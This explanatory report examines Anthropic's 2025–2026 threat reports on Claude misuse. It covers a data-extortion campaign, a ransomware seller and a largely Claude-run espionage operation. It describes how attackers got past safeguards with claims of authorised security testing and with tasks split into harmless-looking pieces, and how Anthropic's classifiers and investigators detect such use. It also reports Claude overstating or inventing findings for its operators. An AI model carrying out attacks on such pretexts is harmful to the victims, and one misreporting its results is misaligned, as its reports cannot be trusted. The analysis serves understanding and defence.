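# Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude misuse in cyberattacks, compared with its earlier threat reports

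## What the reports are and how Anthropic sees misuse

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Since April 2025 it has published reports on people it caught using Claude for hacking, extortion, espionage and other harm. The reports consist mostly of case studies of threat actors, meaning people or groups that carry out or attempt attacks. The fourth came out on 10 September 2026. In its chapter on hacking, Anthropic argues that one person with an AI model can now run attacks that took a team of specialists a year earlier, and that the AI does more of the work by itself. Anthropic had made versions of both arguments in 2025. This reference report examines what Anthropic documented for the first time in September 2026 and how far the published cases support the change it describes.

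### Four reports and a different kind of document

The first report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), is subtitled "March 2025", but the company published it on 23 April. Two of its four case studies concern hacking tools, and the others cover a political influence service and a job scam. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), subtitled "August 2025", contains ten case studies. Anthropic (2025) summarised three of them on a web page for general readers. Neither report states the overall period it covers. The oldest dated activity in the August report is from October 2024, when North Korean hackers tried to open accounts. Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the report's main case, an extortion campaign, in June 2025.

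Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a single operation. The company noticed it in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping its extent, and published a short web page and a full report under the same title on 13 November. The next day it corrected the web page's description of the attack's speed.

The September 2026 report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is much broader. It covers seven areas of harm, including weapons development and biological misuse, and its first chapter, on cyber operations, continues the hacking cases of 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) confirms the release date of 10 September. An Associated Press story, WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), called it the third report since March 2025,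 but it is the fourth by Anthropic's own list, which includes earlier reports from March, August and November 2025.

Anthropic is inconsistent about the period the report covers. The introduction gives the period as the past eight months and the cyber chapter as the past six, but both give the same dates, December 2025 to August 2026. The dates are the safer guide. Dividing a count of victims by six months instead of eight would give a monthly rate a third higher. In the introduction, the dates refer to when Anthropic disrupted the activity, so an operation may have begun earlier. A case from December 2025 therefore became public about nine months later, while the 2025 espionage case became public after about two months.

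*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) appeared on 3 June 2026, between the third and fourth reports. It sorts the behaviour of 832 banned accounts into a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and presents statistics, including counts and risk scores, where the four reports give accounts of individual cases.

### The stages of an attack, and what AI can do in them

An intrusion usually goes through the same stages in roughly the same order. The attacker looks for targets and weak points (reconnaissance), then gets in, for example with a stolen password or through an unpatched software flaw. From the first machine, the attacker moves to others in the network, collecting more passwords along the way (lateral movement). The attacker then copies out data (exfiltration) and uses or sells it. In data extortion, the attacker demands payment for not publishing or selling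 the data, and may also lock the victim's files, which is what traditional ransomware relies on.

A chatbot can help at any of these stages, but a person has to act on its answers, run the code and report the result back. An agent is an AI model that can do these steps itself by using tools. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, over many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is an agent, and the attackers in the main cases of August and November 2025 both used it.

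Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can keep going through a long operation. Orchestration is when an AI divides an operation into tasks and hands them to tools or other agents. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to become what separates the most dangerous actors from the rest, because the individual techniques are spreading to everyone. Scaffolding also makes attacks harder to spot. In the 2025 espionage operation, according to Anthropic, the attackers' framework split the intrusion into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

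Anthropic uses the term "uplift" for the difference AI makes to an attacker. The September 2026 report divides uplift into speed (how fast the attacker works), scale (how many targets the attacker can handle) and depth (how far into each target the attacker gets). The definition compares the harm done with AI to the harm that would have been done without it. The harm without AI is always a judgement by the investigators, because they have no record of the same attack carried out without AI.

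### How Anthropic finds an attack

Anthropic learns of suspicious activity from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to *Threat Intelligence*, its web page about the team that investigates these cases.

Classifiers are automatic filters that check users' requests and Claude's answers, before or after the answer is sent. They are weakest against attacks split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's first report described two other methods for finding patterns that emerge only across many conversations. Clio analyses conversations in bulk while protecting users' privacy, and hierarchical summarisation condenses large volumes of conversation in stages. Anthropic presented its investigations as a way to catch what its standard detection misses.

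The August 2025 report describes cases that Anthropic detected in different ways. Investigators found the main extortion case and a Chinese campaign against Vietnamese targets by actively searching for misuse, which Anthropic calls ad hoc threat hunting. They found a Russian-speaking malware developer using Clio. Public reporting, followed up with private tips from partners, led them to a large number of accounts belonging to North Korean job fraudsters. In the October 2024 case involving North Korean hackers, automatic checks banned two of four new accounts before anyone had entered a prompt.

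Anthropic sometimes detects an attack because it continues for a long time, as happened with the 2025 spying campaign. The spies told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. According to Anthropic, this story gave them enough time to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

After reviewing what an actor did, investigators try to identify the actor, ban the accounts and use the findings to build new filters. They share intelligence with authorities and other companies, including indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses and file names that let defenders check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic also notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. A ban cuts off access to Claude but doesn't disable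 what the actor has already built. The Next Web cites a monitoring system in Mali, described in the surveillance chapter of the September report, that was unaffected by the ban on its developer's account because it ran on AI models installed on the premises.

Anthropic gives many of the actors it tracks a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The label means only that Anthropic has seen the actor misuse AI, and other security firms may know the same people by other names. The numbers had four digits in 2025 and have five in 2026. The espionage group of November 2025 was GTG-1002. In its closing remarks on the cyber cases of September 2026, Anthropic mentions a GTG-10002, "as previously reported", among groups that built their own attack frameworks, but none of the earlier reports has a group with that number. Most likely, Anthropic lengthened its labels and GTG-10002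 is the same group as GTG-1002, although the company does not say so. Guru and colleagues still used GTG-1002 in June. If the two are the same, the mention refers to the 2025 case and is not evidence that the group used Claude again in 2026.

### What Anthropic can see and what it cannot

Anthropic observes misuse through the traffic between a user and Claude. When Claude only answers questions or writes code, that traffic contains the attacker's plans and programs but little sign of whether anybody used them. For three of the four cases in its first report, Anthropic wrote that it had not confirmed any successful deployment.

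Anthropic can see more of an attack when Claude is used as an agent. An agent has to read the output of each command before choosing the next one, so the responses of the victim's machines also pass through Claude. Anthropic used this kind of traffic to estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage operation, based on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. It also noticed that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which fits a model sifting stolen files better than one explaining things to a human.

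The record is still not fully reliable, because in the same operation Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A log in which Claude reports a successful break-in therefore does not prove that there was one. Anthropic says that its investigation validated a handful of intrusions among roughly 30 targets, but does not say how.

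Much of the wording about victims is cautious for this reason. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that the extortion campaign had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, and that the Chinese actor "appears to have compromised" major Vietnamese telecommunications providers. Sometimes there is also outside evidence. Samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine. This is good evidence that the program was circulating, but it doesn't show how many people it harmed.

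Anthropic cannot see everything that attackers do. It has evidence that the spies of 2025 passed their access to other teams, but it does not describe those teams' work. It also cannot watch what an actor does with another company's model, and some actors use several. A hacktivist in the September 2026 report, for example, had agents that vetted findings from different AI models. Anthropic states in both its August and November reports that the cases likely reflect patterns across all the leading AI models. That may well be right, but it is an extrapolation from one company's traffic. Stolen API keys make misuse still harder to see. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a paid service such as Claude at the key owner's expense, so an attacker using a stolen one looks at first like a paying customer.

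### Which cases Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's criteria for choosing cases changed between reports, which limits every comparison between them. Anthropic says the September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel activity it had identified to date. It described the cases in its first report as "representative of broader patterns" in its monitoring, and chose them because they clearly illustrated emerging trends. Some of the difference between the first report and the September 2026 report would therefore exist even if ordinary misuse had not changed.

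Martin (2026) remarked in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic does not share broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects. Without a total, a reader cannot tell whether the cyber cases of September 2026 are a handful out of dozens or out of thousands. Detection has also changed, because Anthropic builds new filters after its investigations, and better filters find more cases. Guru and colleagues say that improved detection may account for part of the rise in risk they measured. Their study also includes only the 832 accounts that had enough detail to classify.

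Selected cases can still show that something has happened. One well-documented example would be enough to support the headline of CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). But a collection of striking examples gives almost no information about how often small actors run such campaigns.

The evidence is also limited to Anthropic's established model lines, since all the cyber cases in the September 2026 report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable models, Fable and Mythos. The only case in the report that involved them was one of distillation, the covert copying of a model's abilities to train a rival. Anthropic says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

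However, attackers also had limited opportunity to use Mythos-class models. Mythos had a gated release in April 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*, and its successor Mythos 5 went at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Fable 5 only on 9 June, with less than three months of the period left. Fable 5 hands certain cyber requests to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and ITPro identifies that model as Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards so conservatively that they caught some harmless requests. An attacker who tried Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 may therefore have received answers from Opus, and Anthropic may have counted the case as Opus misuse.

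## The March and August 2025 reports: from coding help to data extortion

In the two hacking cases in Anthropic's first report, the March 2025 one, Claude wrote and improved tools, and a person decided whether to use them. Four months later, the August report described a criminal who used Claude to run commands inside the networks of organisations being extorted. Most of the other cases in the August report still resembled those in the March report.

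### Two toolmakers in March 2025

One of the March actors, already a skilled developer, was collecting leaked usernames and passwords for internet-connected security cameras and wanted software that would use them to get into the cameras. The system drew on commercial services that sell breached data and on private groups that trade stealer logs, files of saved passwords and browsing data that malware has copied from infected computers. According to Anthropic, Claude rewrote the actor's collection software to make it easier to maintain, wrote scripts for gathering the addresses of possible targets, built a system for processing stealer logs posted on Telegram, and improved the search features. Much of this is routine software work, and Anthropic concedes that a harmless user might ask for some of it. The company banned the account because of what the tools were for. It does not know whether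 the actor ever got into a camera.

The other actor was a novice with little formal coding skill, building tools for doxing (exposing private information about people) and for controlling other people's computers remotely. The doxing toolkit was basic at first and probably off the shelf. With Claude's help, the novice added facial recognition and a search of the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers do not reach. A second program, for producing malware, grew from a simple script generator into an application with a graphical interface. It was meant to produce files that security software would miss and that would keep the attacker's access to an infected machine. Anthropic did not confirm that anyone had deployed this malware and reports no test of whether the files escaped detection.

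Claude therefore saved the skilled developer time, and it wrote programs that the novice probably could not have written alone. Anthropic drew its main lesson from the novice, arguing that AI might let less capable people do work that previously required more skill. The case supports this for building tools, but it provides no evidence about break-ins because the record ends with the finished program.

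Claude made operational decisions in one of the March cases, which involved a political influence service rather than hacking. It decided when each of more than a hundred fake social media accounts should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic wrote that users were starting to have models "semi-autonomously orchestrate" such networks of accounts, and it expected the trend to continue as agents improved.

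### Where "vibe hacking" came from

The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), an article on the website of the software writer Martin Fowler. It means building a program by telling a language model what to make, trying the result and asking for changes, without looking at the code. Its criminal counterpart, "vibe hacking", was in use before Anthropic adopted it. On 30 June 2025, LeadDev's *"Vibe hacking" signals seismic shift for engineering leaders* (2025) cited Matthew Gault of Wired as using the term for a rising wave of attacks that use AI.

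Anthropic credited the term to unnamed security researchers and used it more narrowly, for attackers who have coding agents carry out operations on victims' networks. The attacker gives the AI a general goal and lets it work out and perform the steps. The March novice would count as a vibe hacker in LeadDev's sense but not in Anthropic's. Even the criminal Anthropic called a vibe hacker doesn't fully fit its definition, since this person gave Claude a long written guide to preferred methods.

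### One operator and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic calls this criminal GTG-2002. Gizmodo reported that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said the campaign appeared to come from an individual hacker outside the United States. Anthropic does not name a country. Its reconstruction of the operator's instructions includes a request for answers in Russian, which is a clue to the operator's language but not to any government's involvement.

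The organisations worked in government, healthcare, the emergency services and religion. Anthropic also mentions a defence contractor and a financial institution in its account of the stolen data. It is unclear whether all 17 organisations were broken into, because Anthropic has not published a count of confirmed break-ins. Anthropic describes them as "potentially" affected in its full report and "targeted" on its web page, while OODA Loop called them "hacked parties" in its summary.

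The length of the campaign is uncertain too. In the August report, Anthropic placed all 17 organisations within "just the last month". The Hacker News (2025) dated the operation to July 2025, although Anthropic had already identified the activity in June. Gizmodo reported that it had lasted more than three months. The operation may have run for about three months, with 17 organisations targeted in only one of them. If 17 is instead the total for all three months, the rate was about six organisations a month, a third of what the August report implies. This uncertainty affects any comparison with the number of victims in later cases.

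### The intrusions, stage by stage

The operator ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. A file of standing instructions gave Claude the same background in every session. In it, the operator claimed to be an authorised security tester working for companies under official support contracts. The file also set out attack methods, a way of ranking targets and a seven-step checklist for each new network. Anthropic describes the file as a guide to the operator's preferences that still left tactical and strategic decisions to Claude.

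For reconnaissance, Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways employees use to connect to an organisation's network from outside. It identified vulnerable ones and sorted the results by country and technology. The operator chose victims from whatever these scans and public information revealed, which probably explains why the campaign's targets included both religious institutions and a defence contractor.

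It is less clear whether Claude or the operator gained initial access. The August report describes Claude finding weak gateways and supporting the intrusions that followed. In November, Anthropic wrote that the actor had begun with compromised VPNs with access to the internal network, and one of the session summaries reconstructed in August refers to access details that someone had supplied. The operator may therefore have given Claude initial access in at least some cases.

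Inside a network, Claude Code looked for the most important machines, such as databases and the servers that manage user accounts. It extracted passwords and helped the operator gain higher privileges and move to other computers during the intrusion. It also disguised the operator's tools as legitimate programs to evade antivirus software. When a disguise failed, Claude suggested others. Exchanges like this are the basis for Anthropic's warning that AI-generated attacks can adapt to defences in real time. The example shows quick adaptation to one defence, antivirus software, and Anthropic does not report how often the new disguises worked.

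The stolen material included social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by US arms-export controls. Claude Code extracted thousands of individual records from several organisations and sorted them by how the operator could make money from them.

### Extortion without encryption

GTG-2002 threatened to publish the data it had copied, without encrypting any files. Good backups let an organisation restore encrypted files without paying a ransom, but they can't stop stolen data from being published. Extortion without encryption is older than AI agents. Clop, a Russian-speaking gang formed in 2019, increasingly uses this method. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters made similar pay-or-leak demands in the cases Anthropic published in 2026.

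The operator seems to have been able to do more than steal data. In a report that Anthropic reconstructed, Claude listed what its access to one victim allowed, including encrypting the whole network and destroying the backups. Anthropic does not explain why the operator preferred theft alone. One likely reason is that a language model is well suited to this kind of extortion. The strength of a threat to publish depends on how well the criminal knows what is in the files, and a lone criminal with data from many victims at once has little hope of reading it all. Claude could read the files and pick out the most damaging material.

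Claude used the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand. The published examples of this work are simulations that Anthropic's investigators wrote after analysing files from the real operation, so they illustrate the type of document but not the exact wording. One is a "profit plan" for an organisation partly funded by donations. It lists the organisation's budget, cash, endowment, salaries, and donors with their giving history. It then gives the operator four ways to make money: extort the organisation, sell the data, extort the major donors one by one, or start with the organisation and fall back on the other options. Each option includes an estimate of the price, the revenue or the chance of success. Anthropic does not report whether these estimates were accurate.

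The ransom notes described the consequences of refusing to pay. The simulated note, addressed to a defence supplier's executives by name, warns of cancelled contracts, fines, lawsuits from employees and closure of the business. It presents the demand as a fraction of those losses and threatens to send the material to regulators, competitors and newspapers. According to Anthropic, the real notes contained exact financial figures, numbers of employees and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. They set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time, and gave each victim a separate contact address. Claude produced them as visually alarming web-style pages that appeared when the victims' machines started up.

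In its full report, Anthropic described ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but it wrote in the report's key findings that demands "occasionally" exceeded $500,000, and on the web page that they "sometimes" did. Most demands probably fell within the range, and a few were higher. The web page also uses "ransoms" where the full report uses "ransom demands", which could suggest that victims paid such sums. Gizmodo reported that it was unclear how much the hacker had extorted or how many victims had paid.

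### How much Claude did alone

According to Anthropic, Claude decided how best to get into networks, which data to copy, how much money to demand and how to word the threats. The operator chose extortion as the goal, supplied the cover story and the methods, and gave orders along the way. In one reconstructed session, the operator asked Claude to repair attack tools, extract the database of user accounts, find the financial systems and obtain citizens' records. The summary of that session lists several commercial targets as abandoned and a government financial institution as the main focus. In another session, the operator had turned off the requirement that a user approve the agent's actions, so Claude could carry out a chain of steps on the operator's orders without stopping.

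Anthropic's descriptions of this division of labour changed within three months. In August, Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop reported. In November, when Anthropic compared the case with the Chinese espionage campaign it had just discovered, it wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both statements can be true if "end-to-end" means that Claude took part in every stage, from the first scan to the ransom note. But the August interview could easily have led readers to conclude that Claude worked with little direction, which the November wording rules out. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the espionage campaign but never gave an estimate for GTG-2002, so a comparison of the two has to rely on these descriptions.

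Anthropic's claims about uplift also vary. In its summary of the August case, it wrote that the attacks would have been "more difficult and time-consuming" for an individual to carry out by hand. A few pages later, it wrote that a single operator can achieve the impact of a whole criminal team, and on the web page that such attacks "would otherwise have required a team". The evidence fits the weaker claim well, since one person handled scanning, intrusion, tool development, data analysis and negotiation material for many organisations in a short time. The stronger claim requires an estimate of what this person could have done with ordinary hacking tools, which Anthropic does not provide.

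### A ransomware seller who could not write ransomware

GTG-5004, another actor in the August report, resembled the March novice but was already selling malware. This person was based in Britain and had been active on dark web forums since at least January 2025. They offered ransomware-as-a-service, in which a developer supplies the malware and other criminals carry out the attacks. The ransomware program alone cost $400. A full kit, including a console for managing victims and tools for controlling infected machines, cost $800. A separate tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller advertised the products on criminal forums but labelled them for education and research only.

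Anthropic judged the seller's dependence on Claude to be "seemingly complete". The seller did not appear able to write the encryption, the protection against analysis or the parts that work deep inside Windows, and could not fix faults in complex components without help. Yet Anthropic's technical analysis found the ransomware capable. The seller improved it through repeated prompting. Early versions could encrypt files and avoid some detection, later ones also stopped victims from recovering their files, and the latest had better methods of delivery and remote control.

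This is stronger evidence than the March case because it includes public advertisements as well as code. Harm to victims remains unproven. Anthropic wrote on its web page that the packages "were sold", but the full report documents only offers and prices, with no mention of a buyer or an infected organisation. Anthropic also inferred the person's level of skill from what they asked Claude to do. A skilled person who delegates everything can look much like an unskilled one, although repeated failure to fix simple faults would be a good sign of real dependence.

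Research on criminal forums suggests that such people were uncommon. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, dating back more than 15 years. They found little sign that criminals were widely using AI to overcome a lack of skill. Those who benefited from coding assistants were mostly skilled already, and they used them for generic programming, instead of copying code from elsewhere or looking things up. Low-skilled criminals got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts served them better. AI made more difference in areas that were already highly automated, such as running bots and social fraud.

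GTG-5004 is compatible with this finding. Anthropic shows that at least one person with little skill could build ransomware with Claude, and Hughes and colleagues show that few people on the forums seemed to be doing anything similar. Low-skilled criminals prefer ready-made tools, and GTG-5004 supplied them. A buyer with $400 did not need to use AI. If AI increases the number of suppliers or lowers their prices, it could affect unskilled criminals who never use it themselves. Neither source has the sales figures that would show whether this happened.

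The Russian-speaking malware developer in the August report fits the pattern of the forums better. This person understood the inner workings of Windows well but, according to Anthropic, relied heavily on Claude to write the code. The malware was disguised as ordinary applications, including Zoom and cryptocurrency trading tools.

### Nine months against Vietnam

The Chinese-linked campaign against Vietnamese targets lasted nine months, three times as long as the longest estimate for GTG-2002. Anthropic used MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attacker behaviour, to measure Claude's involvement. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, or attacker aims, such as gaining access, keeping it or stealing data. The actor used Claude for 12 of the 14.

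This number measures breadth, so an actor who asks one question about each of 12 tactics gets the same score as one who leaves all 12 to an agent. Anthropic describes Claude as an assistant here, serving as technical adviser, programmer, security analyst and operational consultant. Claude wrote tools for scanning Vietnamese internet addresses and attacking websites, helped crack passwords, and analysed reconnaissance results to plan movement through networks. The people behind the campaign were already experienced with Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, so Claude gave them speed and convenience more than missing knowledge.

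Anthropic's two publications differ on the outcome. The full report describes an apparent compromise of telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems, while the web page mentions only "an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications infrastructure". The full report is more detailed and probably reflects the investigators' view better, but Anthropic does not confirm the compromise there either. The link to China is also an assessment, based on the actor's working methods, use of Chinese and choice of targets, which matched China's strategic interests in Southeast Asia. Anthropic called these traits consistent with Chinese state-linked hacking groups but did not name a group or an agency.

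### The exception among the cases of 2025

GTG-2002 is the only one of the ten August case studies in which Anthropic describes Claude operating inside victims' networks. In one other case, Anthropic blocked North Korean hackers before they entered a prompt. In the remaining eight, Claude wrote code or text, or analysed data, for people who ran the operations themselves. North Korean job fraudsters, for example, used it mostly for the programming work their employers had hired them to do. Front-end development, the visible part of websites and applications, made up 61 percent of their activity.

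Some of the fraud cases come closer to automation. One actor connected Claude to stealer logs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools and data, and had it build profiles of victims from their browsing habits. A Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users sent Claude requests for emotionally convincing messages to use in romance scams. Claude did not break into a computer in either case. The evidence on the smaller cases is also thin. Anthropic printed identical descriptions of methods for a shop selling stolen credit cards and a service selling synthetic identities. At least one is probably a copying mistake, and The Hacker News repeated the card-checking details in its summary of the identity service.

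The August report's main finding, that criminals now used AI to perform attacks and not only to get advice, therefore depended on a single case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, supports the view that such cases were unusual. It concluded that human-AI collaboration was still the dominant pattern in cyber operations, with AI automating technical subtasks such as writing code or identifying targets. That review was published in February 2026, before most of the period covered by Anthropic's September report.

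### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic banned the accounts in all the March cases and in the August extortion and ransomware cases. After GTG-2002, it also worked on a classifier for this type of activity and on another detection method that would let its standard enforcement system catch similar behaviour. The full August report says Anthropic had begun developing the classifier, while the August web page says it had developed it. Anthropic shared technical indicators of the attack with "key partners" according to one version and "relevant authorities" according to the other. Neither version mentions warning the 17 organisations, although Anthropic or the authorities may have done so privately.

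After the ransomware case, Anthropic introduced new methods for detecting when someone uploads, modifies or generates malware on its platform. After the Vietnam campaign, it added monitoring and shared intelligence with authorities. These measures target behaviour as well as accounts, which is sensible because a banned user can try to return under another name.

GTG-2002's cover story also posed a problem, because the group had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing, and real security testers truthfully say the same every day. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic discovered within weeks of the August report used much the same story.

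## The November 2025 report: a Chinese espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

The espionage group GTG-1002 left more of its attack to Claude than the August extortionist had. Its operators chose the targets and approved a few steps, and Claude did most of the work in between. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack to run largely without human intervention at scale. Security researchers began to dispute that claim within a day of the report's publication, and some of their objections still stand.

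### Targets, victims and the link to China

The group targeted roughly thirty large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic did not name them. As many as four of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic told the newspaper that the group had not breached the US government, but the company would not say whether any part of the government had been a target.

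Some later accounts were less precise about who was targeted and who was breached. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported breaches at 30 or more organisations, which confuses targets with victims. At a congressional hearing on 17 December 2025, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country", but the written testimony of Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described the targets as foreign governments and global companies (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). In June 2026, Guru and colleagues listed critical infrastructure among the compromised targets, which the November report did not mention. They may have meant chemical or financial firms, which many governments count as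 critical infrastructure.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence" but gave no reasons in its November report. Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks. These hours suggest where the operators live and that they have regular jobs, but not who employs them. The attribution therefore depends mainly on the infrastructure evidence, which Anthropic has not published. China's foreign ministry replied that the company was making accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's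 *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American model when they could have built something in-house, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. But Graham testified that the operators spread their work over many accounts and routed it through a private network that hid its origin, so they seem to have been trying to avoid notice. They more likely chose Claude because it was good at the job, which is also Graham's explanation.

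### From choosing a target to writing up the results

People had to build the attack framework before Claude could do anything. It connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools through the Model Context Protocol, tracked each intrusion and moved it from one stage to the next. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

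Anthropic divides what followed into six phases. In the first, a person selected the target, with almost no involvement from Claude. The operators also gave Claude their cover story about security testing during this phase.

The second phase was reconnaissance. Claude examined the systems of several targets at once and kept a separate record for each. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. Claude needed almost no guidance for this, but according to Klein, it could not test the systems it had found until a human had reviewed the list.

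In the third phase, Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked whether the code would work and reported its findings. A human operator then had to approve the actual break-in. Anthropic published an example in which Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the network, tried them on different systems and worked out what each one opened. Anthropic is inconsistent about how much human approval this needed. In its overview, it wrote that humans authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through the network. In its account of the fourth phase, it wrote that humans reviewed the credentials and authorised access only to "particularly sensitive systems", which would have left Claude free to enter the others without approval.

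Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. It searched databases, extracted account details and proprietary information, and sorted the material by its value to an intelligence service. A human approved what the group would finally take. In Anthropic's example, this review took five to twenty minutes after two to six hours of work by Claude. By then, Claude had created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the complete results to a "local system". Anthropic does not explain whose system this was. If it belonged to the attackers, they had stolen the data before the human reviewed it.

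The sixth phase, documentation, ran throughout the campaign and needed no approval. Claude kept structured notes on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. The notes let the operators resume after an interruption or hand the work to a colleague.

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. When Magaziner asked why it had taken so long, Graham said the attackers had used a hidden network, split the attack into harmless-looking parts and deceived the model. One of the company's automatic systems eventually raised an alert, and human investigators took over. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and begun prototyping an early-warning system for autonomous ones.

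### What 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the company has described that work in several ways. In the full report, Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical" work, meaning the technical steps of the attack, and estimated the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". On its web page, Anthropic applied it to "the campaign". Graham gave the clearest description in written testimony, saying that Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks and that people did the rest, which were reviewing its output and directing it.

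On the web page, Anthropic also wrote that humans were needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". This is compatible with the human share of 10 to 20 percent only if the two figures count different things. Claude handled thousands of requests at the peak of the operation, so six decisions would be far less than one percent of the total if each counted as one request. The human share must therefore include the effort of reading and checking results, or give decisions extra weight. It doesn't seem to be a share of time either. In the two published examples, the operator's part comes to about 3 to 5 percent of the total time, if Claude's shortest time is paired with the operator's shortest and the longest with the longest. Anthropic has not published the calculation.

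The four to six decisions are "per hacking campaign", and in the full report a campaign begins when an operator enters a target, so the figure probably applies to each target rather than to the whole operation. Thirty targets would then need 120 to 180 decisions, or somewhat fewer, because most of the attempts failed and would not have reached the later approvals. This is still little work for an operation of this size.

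Graham gave a second estimate, which he called preliminary, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. That would put the AI's share at about 91 percent (10 of 11), close to the top of the range. Both estimates come from the same investigation, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Neither estimate appears to include building the framework, which happened before the activity Anthropic used to estimate the 80 to 90 percent. The framework, rather than Claude, also did some of the coordination. According to the full report, its "orchestration logic" tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase. The 80 to 90 percent is best understood as Claude's share of the technical work after people had built the system and chosen a target.

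Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) went much further, reporting that Anthropic had uncovered what it called the first documented "fully automated cyberattack". Klein told CyberScoop that the company had deliberately not called it fully automatic, because the attack still needed a human operator. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the published details better.

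### The corrected speed

The web page originally gave the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original figure was probably hundreds of times too high. The full report also refers to multiple operations per second.

The lower speed weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. In the full report, the company wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". A person typing prompts could not keep up several requests per second, so the tempo is good evidence of automation. But a simple script can send requests that fast, and the attackers were running many copies of Claude on several targets at once, so Claude's ability to make sensible choices has to be judged from what it did between approvals. Anthropic has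 published only summaries of that activity.

### Claude's false reports to its operators

Claude frequently overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to validate all claimed results carefully, and that this "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

These errors help explain why the operators stayed involved. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would exaggerate its access and capabilities, "and that's what required the human review". In his paraphrase of a typical intervention, an operator asked Claude whether it was sure. Some of the approvals were therefore checks on Claude's accuracy, since an operator who let it continue after a false report of success would have wasted hours trying to use access that did not exist.

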